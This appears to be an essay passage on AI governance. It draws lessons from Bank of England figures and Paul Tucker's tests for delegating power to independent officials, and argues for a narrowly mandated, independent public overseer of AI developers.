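The governor of the Bank of England thinks that even central banks' independence is not robust enough for their work on financial stability, where it is more exposed to political and private pressure. In *Central bank independence*, a speech at Columbia University, Bailey (2026) traces the modern form of independence to the high inflation of the 1970s and calls the concept incomplete. He also warns that financial stability policy could become pro-cyclical, which means that officials relax it in good times, when banks are taking on the risks that cause the next crisis.

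A supervisor's independence is harder to protect partly because financial stability has no single target. A central banker who resists pressure to cut rates can point to inflation above the target, while a supervisor who wants banks to hold more capital in a good year can point only to the risk of a future crisis. An AI overseer would have the same problem. After five years without a disaster, a developer could say that the rules were unnecessary, and the overseer would struggle to prove that they had prevented one.

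A clear mandate could help. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues in *Balancing financial stability and growth* that officials deserve independence only to pursue a goal set by the elected government, with Parliament checking their performance. He also warns against the "stability of the graveyard". An AI overseer that expected blame for every accident but no credit for useful models would have a reason to approve nothing, so its mandate would need to account for the benefits lost to delay.

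Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, goes further and asks which powers elected politicians should give to independent officials at all. He argues that a government that controlled the printing press could pay for its plans without asking the legislature to raise taxes, so elected leaders are the last people who should have that power. A president who controlled the best AI models might similarly get work done that Congress had refused to fund. This is a good reason to keep a public custodian of AI independent of the president, though *Slaughter* makes that very difficult. It is a weaker reason to make a supervisor independent, because a supervisor doesn't run the models.

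In *Unelected Power* (2018), Tucker sets out several tests for handing a power to independent officials. The legislature should be able to set a clear goal and check whether the officials are meeting it. The public's preferences should be fairly settled, and politicians should have trouble sticking to the goal themselves. The officials' tools should be likely to work. The officials shouldn't have to make major choices about who gains and loses, or about society's values.

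AI oversight clearly passes the test about politicians, who may be tempted to relax safety rules when a rival country catches up or a friendly company complains. It does worse on the others. There is no agreed measure of a model's safety. Delaying a model can also affect jobs, military power and sick people waiting for new drugs, and elected politicians should make choices that large.

An overseer with a narrower job would be better suited to independence. It could check whether developers keep complete logs, protect their weights and stop insiders from misusing their models. These goals are fairly clear, most people would support them, and examiners could test whether a company met them. Decisions about how fast AI should develop could stay with Congress and the president, who would have to defend them in public.
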